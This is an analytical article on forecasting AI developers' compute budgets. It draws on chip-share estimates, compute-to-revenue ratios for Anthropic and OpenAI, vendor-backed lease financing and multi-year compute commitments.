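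Google's internal allocation of chips affects forecasts of DeepMind's compute as well as estimates of its past compute. If Google raised DeepMind's share of its running chips from 46% to 60%, DeepMind would gain almost 500,000 H100e without Google buying more chips or earning more revenue. Forecasters can use contracts and spending to project compute for OpenAI or Anthropic, but for DeepMind they also have to predict how Google will divide its chips.

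### Which chips to count

A developer's share also depends on whether the world total includes all 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 or only those running by then. About 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. The shares below are rough calculations from Epoch AI's central estimates.

| Share at the end of 2025 | 20M sold | 16M running | 12M running |
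|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 15% | 18% | 24% |
| All five developers | 31% | 38% | 51% |

There is little evidence on the delay between a chip's sale and its installation. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The delay from sale could be longer, because chip companies may record a sale when a server manufacturer receives the chips, before they reach a data center. Overheating problems also reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months in early 2025. Three months seems a reasonable central assumption, and under it the five developers' combined share is well under half.

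Dean's world stock includes all chips produced, whether or not they have been installed, so OpenAI's 9% is the figure to compare with Dean's 15% to 20% for 2027. Using 15% instead would wrongly suggest that OpenAI had reached that range two years early. The choice has less effect on how fast a share grows, provided that the forecaster uses the same definition every year and the installation delay does not change much.

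### How long the headroom lasts

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's chip supply only while the developer can still take chips from others. The leading developers' headroom is the compute they do not yet use but could outbid others for.

Epoch AI illustrates how quickly it could run out. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

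**joint share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t**

Suppose two developers together hold 20% of world compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their joint share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five. The example is deliberately simple, and the result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. In the year to November 2026, world compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. At that rate, if the two developers still quadrupled their compute each year, their joint share would double in about 1.6 years and reach 80% in a little over three.

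Growth in the developers' spending suggests that their share is still rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about 4x a year, OpenAI's about 3x, and the compute in newly sold chips about 2.5x. These rates are not strictly comparable, because spending and computing power grow at different rates when prices change.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the two companies to take an even larger share of new supply, about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, August 2026). The 30% seems to require slightly more than the 5 gigawatts each that the interview gives as a minimum for the end of 2026. Each company starts from about 2 gigawatts, so growth to exactly 5 would give them together only 20% of the 30 gigawatts that Patel expects the world to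 add, while growth to 6 would give them 27%.

When most chips are new, a developer's share of the total stock quickly approaches its share of new chips. As a rough calculation, if chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year and the two developers take 30% of sales in 2026 and 45% in 2027, their joint share of all chips sold would rise from 15% at the end of 2025 to 24% in 2026 and 37% in 2027. An equal split would then give each about 18%, within Dean's range for the leader. Dean's share therefore still looks reasonable for 2027, although it would now apply to two companies of similar size.

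To increase their share, the developers may have to buy out existing users, because long-term contracts tie up much of the world's compute. Anthropic has already done something like this by agreeing to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of one of its Memphis data centers and part of another. Dylan Patel says compute costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and the two developers might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the world's compute in 2028. Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt, so it could afford some increase. It could afford less if safety concerns or regulation kept it from releasing its best models. Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell at any likely price.

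### When the headroom runs out

If Dean's leading developer had 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 and its share kept growing 1.5 times a year, it would have all of it by the end of 2031. Two developers of that size, growing at the same rate, would together have all of it by early 2030. In practice, their shares would grow more slowly before then, as the remaining users became more expensive to outbid. From then on, a leading developer's compute could grow only about as fast as the world's.

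Developers that wanted to keep quadrupling their compute would then need the whole industry to quadruple its output each year. Epoch AI estimates that this would require capital expenditure (capex), the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers, to more than double every year. In 2025, the industry added 2.7 times as much compute as in 2024, while the largest cloud companies' capex grew 1.7 times, so new compute per dollar of capex rose about 1.6 times. If that ratio kept rising at the same rate, fourfold growth in compute would need 2.5 times as much capex each year. Capex might have to grow even faster, because part of the 2025 gain may have come from companies putting more of their capex into AI. If the only gain were the historical 30% yearly improvement in chips' cost-effectiveness, capex would have to triple each year.

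Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027. Even doubling each year would bring this to $8 trillion in 2030. One trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's yearly economic output, so $8 trillion would be over 7% of current output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

A single year of doubling is easier to imagine. Dylan Patel, who seems to count more of the supply chain, expects capex to rise from a little over $1 trillion in 2026 to about $2 trillion in 2027. But the largest cloud companies' capex has been growing by about 70% a year and is not on course to double. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that it will rise from $770 billion in 2026 to over $1 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it was also on track to exceed these companies' operating cash flow in the third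 quarter of 2026, so faster growth would depend increasingly on borrowing and other outside money.

If the leader's share could rise no further, its compute would still grow, but more slowly. In Dean's formula, its growth would drop from 3.4 times a year to the growth rate of the world's stock, which is 2.25 times a year on Dean's figures through 2027 and probably less after that. The world's stock would grow even if capex stayed flat, because companies would keep adding chips each year, and the new ones would be better than the old.

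## How revenue becomes a compute budget

The bottom-up method converts revenue into a compute budget by multiplying it by the compute-to-revenue ratio, which is compute spending divided by revenue over the same period. This ratio changes quickly. Anthropic spent more than $10 on compute for each dollar of revenue in 2023, but 58 cents in the third quarter of 2026.

### From sales to compute

Anthropic's finances for 2025 show how the money moves. Epoch AI reconstructed them from figures that The Information, a technology news site, reported near the end of that year:

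1. Customers paid Anthropic $4.5 billion.
2. Running the models for these customers took $2.7 billion of compute. This left $1.8 billion, or a gross margin of 40% (the part of revenue that remains after the cost of serving customers).
3. Compute for research and training cost $4.1 billion.
4. Staff and everything else cost $2.9 billion.
5. Total costs were therefore $9.7 billion, which is $5.2 billion more than revenue. Money from investors covered the difference.

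Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute, about 1.5 times its revenue. Research compute made up 42% of its total costs, serving customers 28%, and staff and other items 30%. Epoch AI calls these estimates "somewhat speculative" because they come from second-hand reports of the accounts.

In the bottom-up formula, the compute budget is r × R from revenue plus F from outside finance. Dividing by revenue, R, gives the compute-to-revenue ratio:

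**compute-to-revenue ratio = r + F / R**

A company's accounts show the ratio but not how it divides into r and F, because money from customers and money from investors can pay the same bills. If Anthropic's revenue paid for compute first, all $4.5 billion went to compute and investors covered the other $2.3 billion. If revenue paid for staff and other costs first, only $1.6 billion was left for compute and investors covered the other $5.2 billion. A forecaster can use the observed ratio of 1.5 or estimate r and F separately, but using 1.5 as r and then adding outside finance would count the investors' money twice.

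### Revenue and compute spending since 2023

Anthropic's figures became much more reliable in October 2026, when it published a prospectus for its planned stock market listing. OpenAI has not published one, so its figures come from leaked financial accounts and from reports of what it told investors. The ratios in the table are calculated from the two columns before them.

| | Revenue | Compute spending | Ratio |
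|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $6.8 billion | 1.84 |
| 2025 | $13 billion | $16.3 billion | 1.25 |
| 2026 | about $36 billion (rough estimate) | $50 billion (planned) | about 1.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | 10.6 |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.5 billion | 6.5 |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 1.6 |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | 0.57 |

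The figure for OpenAI's 2024 revenue comes from audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified and which are described in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. For 2023, the closest figure is a $1 billion run rate that You and Bye report. The 2025 accounts also support Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute that year. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for costs of serving customers, a total of $16.6 billion. The two figures are closer than they should be, because OpenAI also rented compute from other cloud companies and may have paid Microsoft for other things.

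Parekh's *AI* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for 2023 to 2025 from the prospectus, and You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives its compute spending for 2023. The 2025 compute spending of $7.3 billion is less certain, because it comes from a blog post, TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026), which cites reporting on the prospectus. But it is consistent with the quarterly figures. It implies spending of about $2.5 billion a quarter in the second half of 2025, between the $1.4 billion spent in the second quarter of 2025 and the $3.4 billion spent in the first quarter of 2026. Using Epoch AI's earlier total of $6.8 billion would lower the 2025 ratio of compute spending to revenue only from 1.6 to 1.5.

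Anthropic seems likely to maintain in 2026 the fourfold yearly growth in compute spending that Epoch AI measured. Even if it spends no more in the fourth quarter than in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion, or 3.9 times the 2025 total.

OpenAI's slower growth of about 3 times a year will continue only if it carries out its spending plan for 2026. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. First-half results allow a rough check. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* gives revenue of $5.7 billion and $6.7 billion for the first two quarters and operating losses of $9.3 billion and $12.3 billion. Total costs were therefore $34 billion, as much as in all of 2025. If compute made up 48% of costs, as it did in 2025, OpenAI spent about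 $16 billion on it in six months. At a growth rate of 3 times a year, it would spend about $28 billion in the second half and about $45 billion over the full year, so the plan looks a little high but within reach.

Plans can also turn out too low. In April, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Anthropic expected to spend nearly $65 billion on compute in 2026. If OpenAI's share was $50 billion, Anthropic's was about $15 billion, and Anthropic had spent more than that by the end of September.

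### Why a young company can spend more than it earns

A developer has to train a model before it can sell it, and what it spends on training depends more on its competitors than on its own sales. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI's breakdown shows that Z.ai had revenue of $27 million in the first half of 2025 and spent $183 million on research compute but only $9 million on compute for customers, in total about seven times its revenue. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $180 million on compute, or 3.4 times its revenue, and its research compute alone cost far more than it earned from sales.

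Timing also raises the ratio of compute spending to revenue, because a growing company pays for compute before the resulting models earn most of their revenue. Anthropic's $2.5 billion of compute spending in 2024 was 6.5 times its revenue that year but only about half its revenue in 2025. Its $7.3 billion in 2025 was less than a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Spending more than annual revenue on compute can therefore be a sensible investment if revenue grows this fast, but a company can do so only as long as investors or lenders cover the difference.

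The two companies' ratios do not follow the same path as revenue grows, so a forecaster cannot simply apply Anthropic's current ratio to OpenAI. At revenue of about $4 billion to $5 billion a year, OpenAI's ratio (1.8) was fairly similar to Anthropic's (1.6). Since then, Anthropic's has fallen well below 1, while OpenAI's would rise again in 2026 if it spends the planned $50 billion. The 2026 estimate assumes OpenAI's revenue will be about $10 billion in the third quarter and $14 billion in the fourth, in line with its reported run rates.

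### Why Anthropic's ratio fell

The ratio changed abruptly in Anthropic's quarterly figures. Parekh gives it for the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Most of the other compute figures are rough calculations from those two ratios, the half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the quarterly revenue in Lipschultz and Metz's *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (2026).

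| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.9 billion | 2.51 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.4 billion | 1.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | $3.4 billion | $5.0 billion | 1.4 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 0.72 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.5 billion | 0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 0.58 |

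From the first quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew 31-fold and compute spending grew about 6-fold. Demand for coding agents can multiply within months, but a developer can add compute only if the chips have already been made and installed in a data center with enough power. When sales grow faster than the supply of available chips, the ratio of compute spending to revenue falls whether or not the developer wants to spend less. There were signs of such a shortage in the spring of 2026. Kim described heavy users of AI products hitting usage limits after a few prompts and reorganizing their workdays around peak hours.

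A developer that is short of chips can still increase revenue by moving chips from research to serving customers, or by earning more from the chips that already serve them. Anthropic seems to have relied on the second. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, down from 40% in 2025 according to Epoch AI's figures.

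In 2025, Anthropic earned about $1.70 for every dollar of compute it used to serve customers. In the first half of 2026, it earned at least $5.50, by a rough calculation from Downing's estimate. The two sources may classify costs differently, but this is unlikely to explain a threefold increase. It is less clear how much of the gain came from higher prices and how much from more efficient models, software and chips. The Next Web reports only that Anthropic told investors it had made progress in using its compute efficiently.

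This kind of growth is hard to repeat. If serving customers already costs Anthropic less than a fifth of revenue, another large increase in revenue per dollar of compute would have to come from customers paying more for the same compute, or from efficiency gains that Anthropic did not have to pass on through lower prices. Otherwise, revenue and the compute used to serve customers will have to grow at more similar rates.

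### The rise in the third quarter

*Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the ratio rose from 48% to 58% in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's compute bill reached $9.9 billion. About half of that bill, $5.0 billion, was for compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic said in the prospectus that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

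The higher price could account for the whole increase. Suppose, for illustration, that short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute. At the long-term price, the $5.0 billion of short-term compute would have cost $3.3 billion. The total bill would have been $8.2 billion and the ratio about 49%, almost the same as in the second quarter. This calculation overstates the effect if Anthropic also bought short-term compute in the second quarter. Even so, a developer's ratio can rise by ten percentage points without any increase in the compute it uses per dollar of revenue.

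Lower prices for customers had a smaller effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Without these cuts and discounts, the ratio would have been about 56%.

Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as dedicated data centers begin operating. This would lower the ratio if Anthropic bought the same amount of compute, but it could also use the savings to buy more. The second quarter's ratio of 0.48 is probably too low for a forecast, because Anthropic was short of chips and would likely have bought more at a reasonable price. A range of 0.5 to 0.7 seems reasonable for the near future. The ratio for the first nine months of 2026, 0.57, is near the middle of that range. Going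 above 0.7 would probably require more outside money, since Anthropic also has to pay staff and give its cloud partners a share of sales.

In Anthropic's third-quarter accounts, compute made up 57% of the $17.5 billion in operating costs. Staff cost $1.7 billion, or 10%, and a program that matches employees' charitable donations added $2.0 billion in non-cash costs. Everything else came to about $3.9 billion. More than half of the staff costs were paid in stock, so the cash spent on staff was only a few percent of revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million but would have had an operating profit without the donation charge.

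### Research and customers at OpenAI

Research and training take up a much larger share of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 than they did in 2025. Sacra, a firm that analyzes private companies, puts OpenAI's cost of serving customers at $8.4 billion in 2025, about half of that year's $16.3 billion compute total. It reports a projection of $14.1 billion for 2026, which would be 28% of the planned $50 billion. That would leave about $36 billion for research and training, about 4.5 times the 2025 amount.

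TechSpot reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is the cost of serving customers, rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025. That is less than Sacra's figure for inference alone, so the two must use different definitions. OpenAI may count part of the cost of serving free users in another category. Research and development costs rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion, but these include salaries and other expenses as well as compute.

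The division matters for a forecast because the two kinds of spending respond differently to weak sales. If fewer people use ChatGPT, the compute needed to serve them falls. Research compute, which makes up most of OpenAI's increase for 2026, has no such link to revenue. Weak sales in a year would therefore leave OpenAI with a higher ratio unless it cut research or had already found more outside money.

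### Run rate and booked revenue

News reports usually give a developer's run-rate revenue, which reflects its current size, rather than the revenue it booked over the year. The two differ widely in a fast-growing company because booked revenue includes the earlier months, when the company was smaller. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion.

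Anthropic's run rates have closely matched the revenue it later reported. Lipschultz and Metz report that its run rate passed $47 billion in May 2026, and its revenue for that quarter was $11.555 billion, or $46 billion a year. OpenAI's run rates are harder to check. Its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion comes to about $27 billion a year, yet reports in late August put its run rate above $40 billion. Faster growth over the summer could explain the difference. According to Sacra, the run rate grew 35% between the start of July and mid-August, which would bring it to about $40 billion if it was about $30 billion at the end of June. But OpenAI has not yet released a third-quarter revenue figure to confirm this. Its run rates also leave out Microsoft licensing revenue and large one-time deals.

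An estimate of compute spending from a revenue run rate should use a compute-to-revenue ratio from the same months. Multiplying Anthropic's May run rate of $47 billion by its 2025 ratio of 1.6 would give compute spending of $75 billion a year. Its actual spending that quarter was at an annualized rate of about $22 billion, so the estimate would be more than three times too high.

Even booked revenue can change slightly between reports. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.8 billion to investors for the third quarter of 2026, but the amended prospectus gives $16.956 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The quarterly statements are unaudited, but a difference of about 1% is trivial compared with the other uncertainties.

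Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly, because customers mostly pay for what they use and could reduce their use within weeks. The prospectus describes the revenue as "primarily consumption-based", and *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that long-term contracts do not cover much of it. Anthropic has signed long-term contracts for much of its compute, so a fall in revenue would immediately raise its ratio of compute spending to revenue.

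### Gross and net revenue

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion. On October 8, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The higher figure was an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's accounting, so the difference did not come from losing customers.

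Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a Claude model, Anthropic can book the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross booking. OpenAI books only its share of certain partner sales, which is called net booking. If the provider kept $20 of a $100 sale, OpenAI would book $80. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

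The choice between gross and net booking also changes the ratio of compute spending to revenue. Suppose a developer spends $50 on compute for each $100 that customers pay, and the cloud provider keeps $20 of that $100. The ratio is 50% with gross booking and 62.5% with net booking, though the developer uses the same compute and has the same money left either way. Accounting explains part, but not most, of the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's ratios. Raising OpenAI's estimated 2026 revenue by 40%, the increase from $50 billion to $70 billion, would lower its ratio from about 1.4 to 1.0, still well above Anthropic's 0.57.

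The better starting point for OpenAI's compute budget is $50 billion. OpenAI's compute bill excludes the chips Microsoft uses to serve its own cloud customers, so including the full value of sales to those customers in OpenAI's revenue would count the income without the compute that produced it. Anthropic's compute bill, by contrast, covers the same sales as its gross revenue.

Mixing net and gross revenue inflates the compute estimate. OpenAI's 2025 ratio of compute spending to revenue, 1.25, uses net revenue. Multiplying it by the net run rate of $50 billion gives compute spending of about $62 billion a year. Multiplying it by the gross run rate of $70 billion gives about $87 billion, and the additional $25 billion comes only from the change in accounting.

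### A range for revenue growth

Past growth rates vary too much to give a single figure for future revenue. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Epoch AI fitted trends to the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic. It found that OpenAI's was growing 3.4 times a year and Anthropic's 10 times, or 7 times based only on data since July 2025. Both companies expected slower growth in 2026. OpenAI reportedly budgeted for growth of 2.2 times, and Anthropic projected 4 times or less.

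Anthropic beat its projection by a wide margin, with third-quarter revenue about 12 times that of a year earlier. But its revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, a pace that would multiply revenue by about 4.6 over a full year, and Anthropic warns of a further slowdown in its prospectus. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, a pace that would multiply it by only about 1.9 over a year, although growth picked up afterward. A range for annual revenue growth of 2 to 3.4 times for OpenAI and 2 to 4.6 times for Anthropic covers these recent rates and the slower growth that both companies have told investors to expect.

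Whether Anthropic's revenue can cover its compute spending next year depends on where in this range its revenue growth falls. Its third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion and its compute spending to $40 billion. If compute spending grows 4 times over the next year, it will reach about $158 billion. If revenue grows 4.6 times, to $312 billion, it would cover all of the compute, and the ratio of compute spending to revenue would be 0.51. If revenue only doubles, to $136 billion, the ratio would be 1.17 and compute spending would exceed revenue by $22 billion.

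If OpenAI triples the $50 billion it plans to spend on compute in 2026, it will spend $150 billion in 2027. That would be 1.2 to 2.1 times its revenue if revenue grows from about $36 billion in 2026 to between $72 billion and $122 billion in 2027, so OpenAI would need outside money even at the top of that range. OpenAI has at times planned to spend less. Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* reports an earlier internal projection of about $235 billion in total costs for training and running models through 2028. Spending $50 billion in 2026 and $150 billion in 2027 would use up $200 billion of that with a year left. Either OpenAI has since raised its plans or its compute spending will have to grow much more slowly than 3 times a year.

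## How outside money enlarges the budget

A developer can get more compute than its sales would pay for in three ways. It can sell shares, rent from cloud companies that have already bought the chips, or sign a long lease so that lenders will pay for the chips it uses. Anthropic has done all three, and its prospectus and its suppliers' filings make it the best-documented case.

### Shares and rent

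Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, then offered 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each. At the midpoint, the sale would raise about $59 billion before fees. That is one and a half times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter, but it is a one-time sum. A forecaster who expects the money to last two years would enter about $30 billion a year as outside finance, F in the bottom-up formula.

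Some investors are also suppliers, and their money comes with conditions. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's filings that Amazon has agreed to a credit facility that becomes available only as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of compute (*Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

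These conditions make the bottom-up forecast more sensitive to revenue. In the earlier example, overestimating revenue by 20% made the compute forecast only 10% too high, because outside finance stayed the same. If investors provide less when revenue falls short, the error could be 20%.

Renting spreads the cost of chips and buildings over many years, though it brings in no cash. Parekh puts the cost of building a gigawatt of AI data center capacity at more than $50 billion. At Dylan Patel's figure of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, a developer could rent that gigawatt for $10 billion to $15 billion a year. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about 5% of its compute bill. By the end of June, it had signed $321.4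 billion of leases that had not yet started.

### Borrowing against a lease

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, though its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt supporting the plan, none of which Anthropic had to borrow itself.

About $34.5 billion of this debt pays for more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs:

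1. Anthropic commits to leasing the chips for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, an equipment company set up for the deal, borrows the money from investors led by funds that Apollo manages. It buys the chips and owns them.
3. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive. Epoch AI expects them to have paid about $24 billion by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If it stops paying, the equipment company can sell the chips.

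Broadcom, which sells the chips, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying and reselling the chips does not raise enough to repay them. In vendor-supported financing like this, a supplier backs a deal that increases its own sales with its credit rating, while others provide the cash. The debt has three layers, and 董 reports a small amount of equity beneath them.

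| Layer | Amount | Interest | Backed by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior debt | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2, senior debt | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior debt | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None; the owner keeps what is left | No |

Losses fall first on the owner, then on the junior lenders, then on Broadcom, and last on the senior lenders. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while all $34.5 billion of debt was outstanding, and nobody took over the lease. If the chips sold for $32 billion, the senior lenders would be repaid in full, the junior lenders would lose $2.5 billion, the owner would lose its $0.8 billion, and Broadcom would pay nothing. If the chips sold for only $15 billion, the junior lenders would lose everything and Broadcom would owe the senior lenders $15 billion. Broadcom's reported maximum is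 $29 billion, so the senior lenders would lose money only if the chips sold for less than $1 billion or Broadcom could not pay.

The actual losses would probably be smaller, because the lenders pay out gradually and the lease payments reduce the debt. But the example shows that Broadcom carries most of the risk that used AI chips lose their value.

### The data centers

The chips also need buildings and power. Project companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

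Lenders to these projects also take the risk that the buildings will be late or never finished, which lenders for the chips mostly avoid. At Lake Mariner, the site Epoch AI describes in most detail, the developer TeraWulf has committed to fund completion of the buildings, and Google's support takes effect only when each lease begins. The $3.2 billion of debt there pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the main layer of chip debt, even though Google is at least as strong a backer as Broadcom. Epoch AI suggests lenders are charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support.

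### How much the guarantees did

Epoch AI concludes from this case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading developers' compute. This seems right for the near term, but it depends heavily on the suppliers. Only the $4.5 billion junior layer, about 9% of the $49.7 billion of debt, lacks supplier backing.

The guarantee probably had a modest effect on the cost of borrowing. Junior lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders, but part of that compensates them for being repaid last, so Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's support. Repaying $34.5 billion in five equal yearly payments would cost roughly $8.2 billion a year at 6% interest and $8.8 billion at 8.5%. Without the guarantee, Anthropic's payments would therefore be about 7% higher if lenders still provided the whole sum at the junior rate.

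The deal shows that investors would lend $4.5 billion against Anthropic's promise and the chips alone. It is much less certain that they would have lent $34.5 billion on those terms. If the market for loans without a supplier's guarantee is small, developers can borrow little more than their suppliers are willing to guarantee.

This could become a problem as the deals grow. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to support more than 20 gigawatts for several developers through 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would take about $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would back about $600 billion of it if it covered the same share. Less would be at risk at any one time, since developers would already be paying down the earlier leases, but lenders might still start to doubt that Broadcom could pay.

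The next deal was almost twice as large. In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley agreed to provide $63 billion to fund Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Broadcom backs this deal too, as Dina reported. The terms may have been worse. Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* that Anthropic offered Blackstone a total return above 10% and that infrastructure financing had become more expensive. This return is not directly comparable with the 8.5% on the earlier junior debt, because Blackstone may be taking a different kind of risk. The October deal supports Epoch AI's conclusion about the amount of money available, but suggests that the money is getting more expensive.

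### From headline commitments to yearly budgets

News reports usually give a developer's commitments as one large total. In September, Parekh compared $517 billion for Anthropic with $750 billion for OpenAI, but the two figures measure different things. The Information got Anthropic's figure by adding up the maximum values of deals announced over eleven months. OpenAI's figure is its own forecast of compute spending through 2030, up from $665 billion earlier in the year.

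Such totals look so large beside a yearly budget largely because the contracts run for many years. Amazon and Google account for more than $300 billion of Anthropic's $517 billion, but that is spread over roughly ten years, so they add about $30 billion a year on average. Contracts with the smaller cloud companies Lambda and Nscale are worth about $80 billion over six years, or $13 billion a year.

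Anthropic's prospectus has since replaced the reporters' total with a better one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the amounts due by date, which allow a rough conversion to yearly spending:

| Period | Commitments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
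| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

Dividing the $900.9 billion evenly over the 19 years would give $47 billion a year. That is much too low for 2028, when new data centers will be operating, and too high for the 2040s, when only the longest contracts will remain. Payments start gradually because Anthropic pays for capacity only once the supplier delivers it. Sean (2026) explains this for the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

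The $70.7 billion is more useful as a minimum than as a forecast. It is about 3.3 times what Anthropic spent on compute in the previous twelve months. The company can also add more at short notice, as it did in the third quarter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If revenue grows faster than that, Anthropic will probably want to buy more compute.

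Anthropic would find it harder to spend less. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. In June, its own customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If sales were weak, its compute would therefore fall only slowly at first, but it would use up its cash quickly.

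OpenAI's $750 billion needs different treatment because it is already a forecast of spending. If it covers 2026 to 2030 and begins with the $50 billion planned for 2026, spending would have to grow by a factor of about 1.6 each year, reaching roughly $80 billion in 2027 and $300 billion in 2030. If spending instead tripled to $150 billion in 2027, only $550 billion would remain for the next three years, an average of $183 billion a year. So even OpenAI's raised forecast allows only about one more year of tripling.

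### Exit clauses and the SpaceX contract

Some commitments can end early. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity online. The payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026), but after the first three months, either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. By October the two had agreed to a larger deal, which *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares with the original.

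The last two rows of the table are rough calculations. For the May terms, they assume that Anthropic paid half the normal price during the first two months.

| SpaceX contract | May terms | October terms |
|---|---|---|
| Headline total | nearly $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Earliest exit | early November 2026 | April and May 2027, for two separate agreements |
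| Payments in one calendar year if nobody leaves | $8.8 billion (2026) | $37 billion (2027) |
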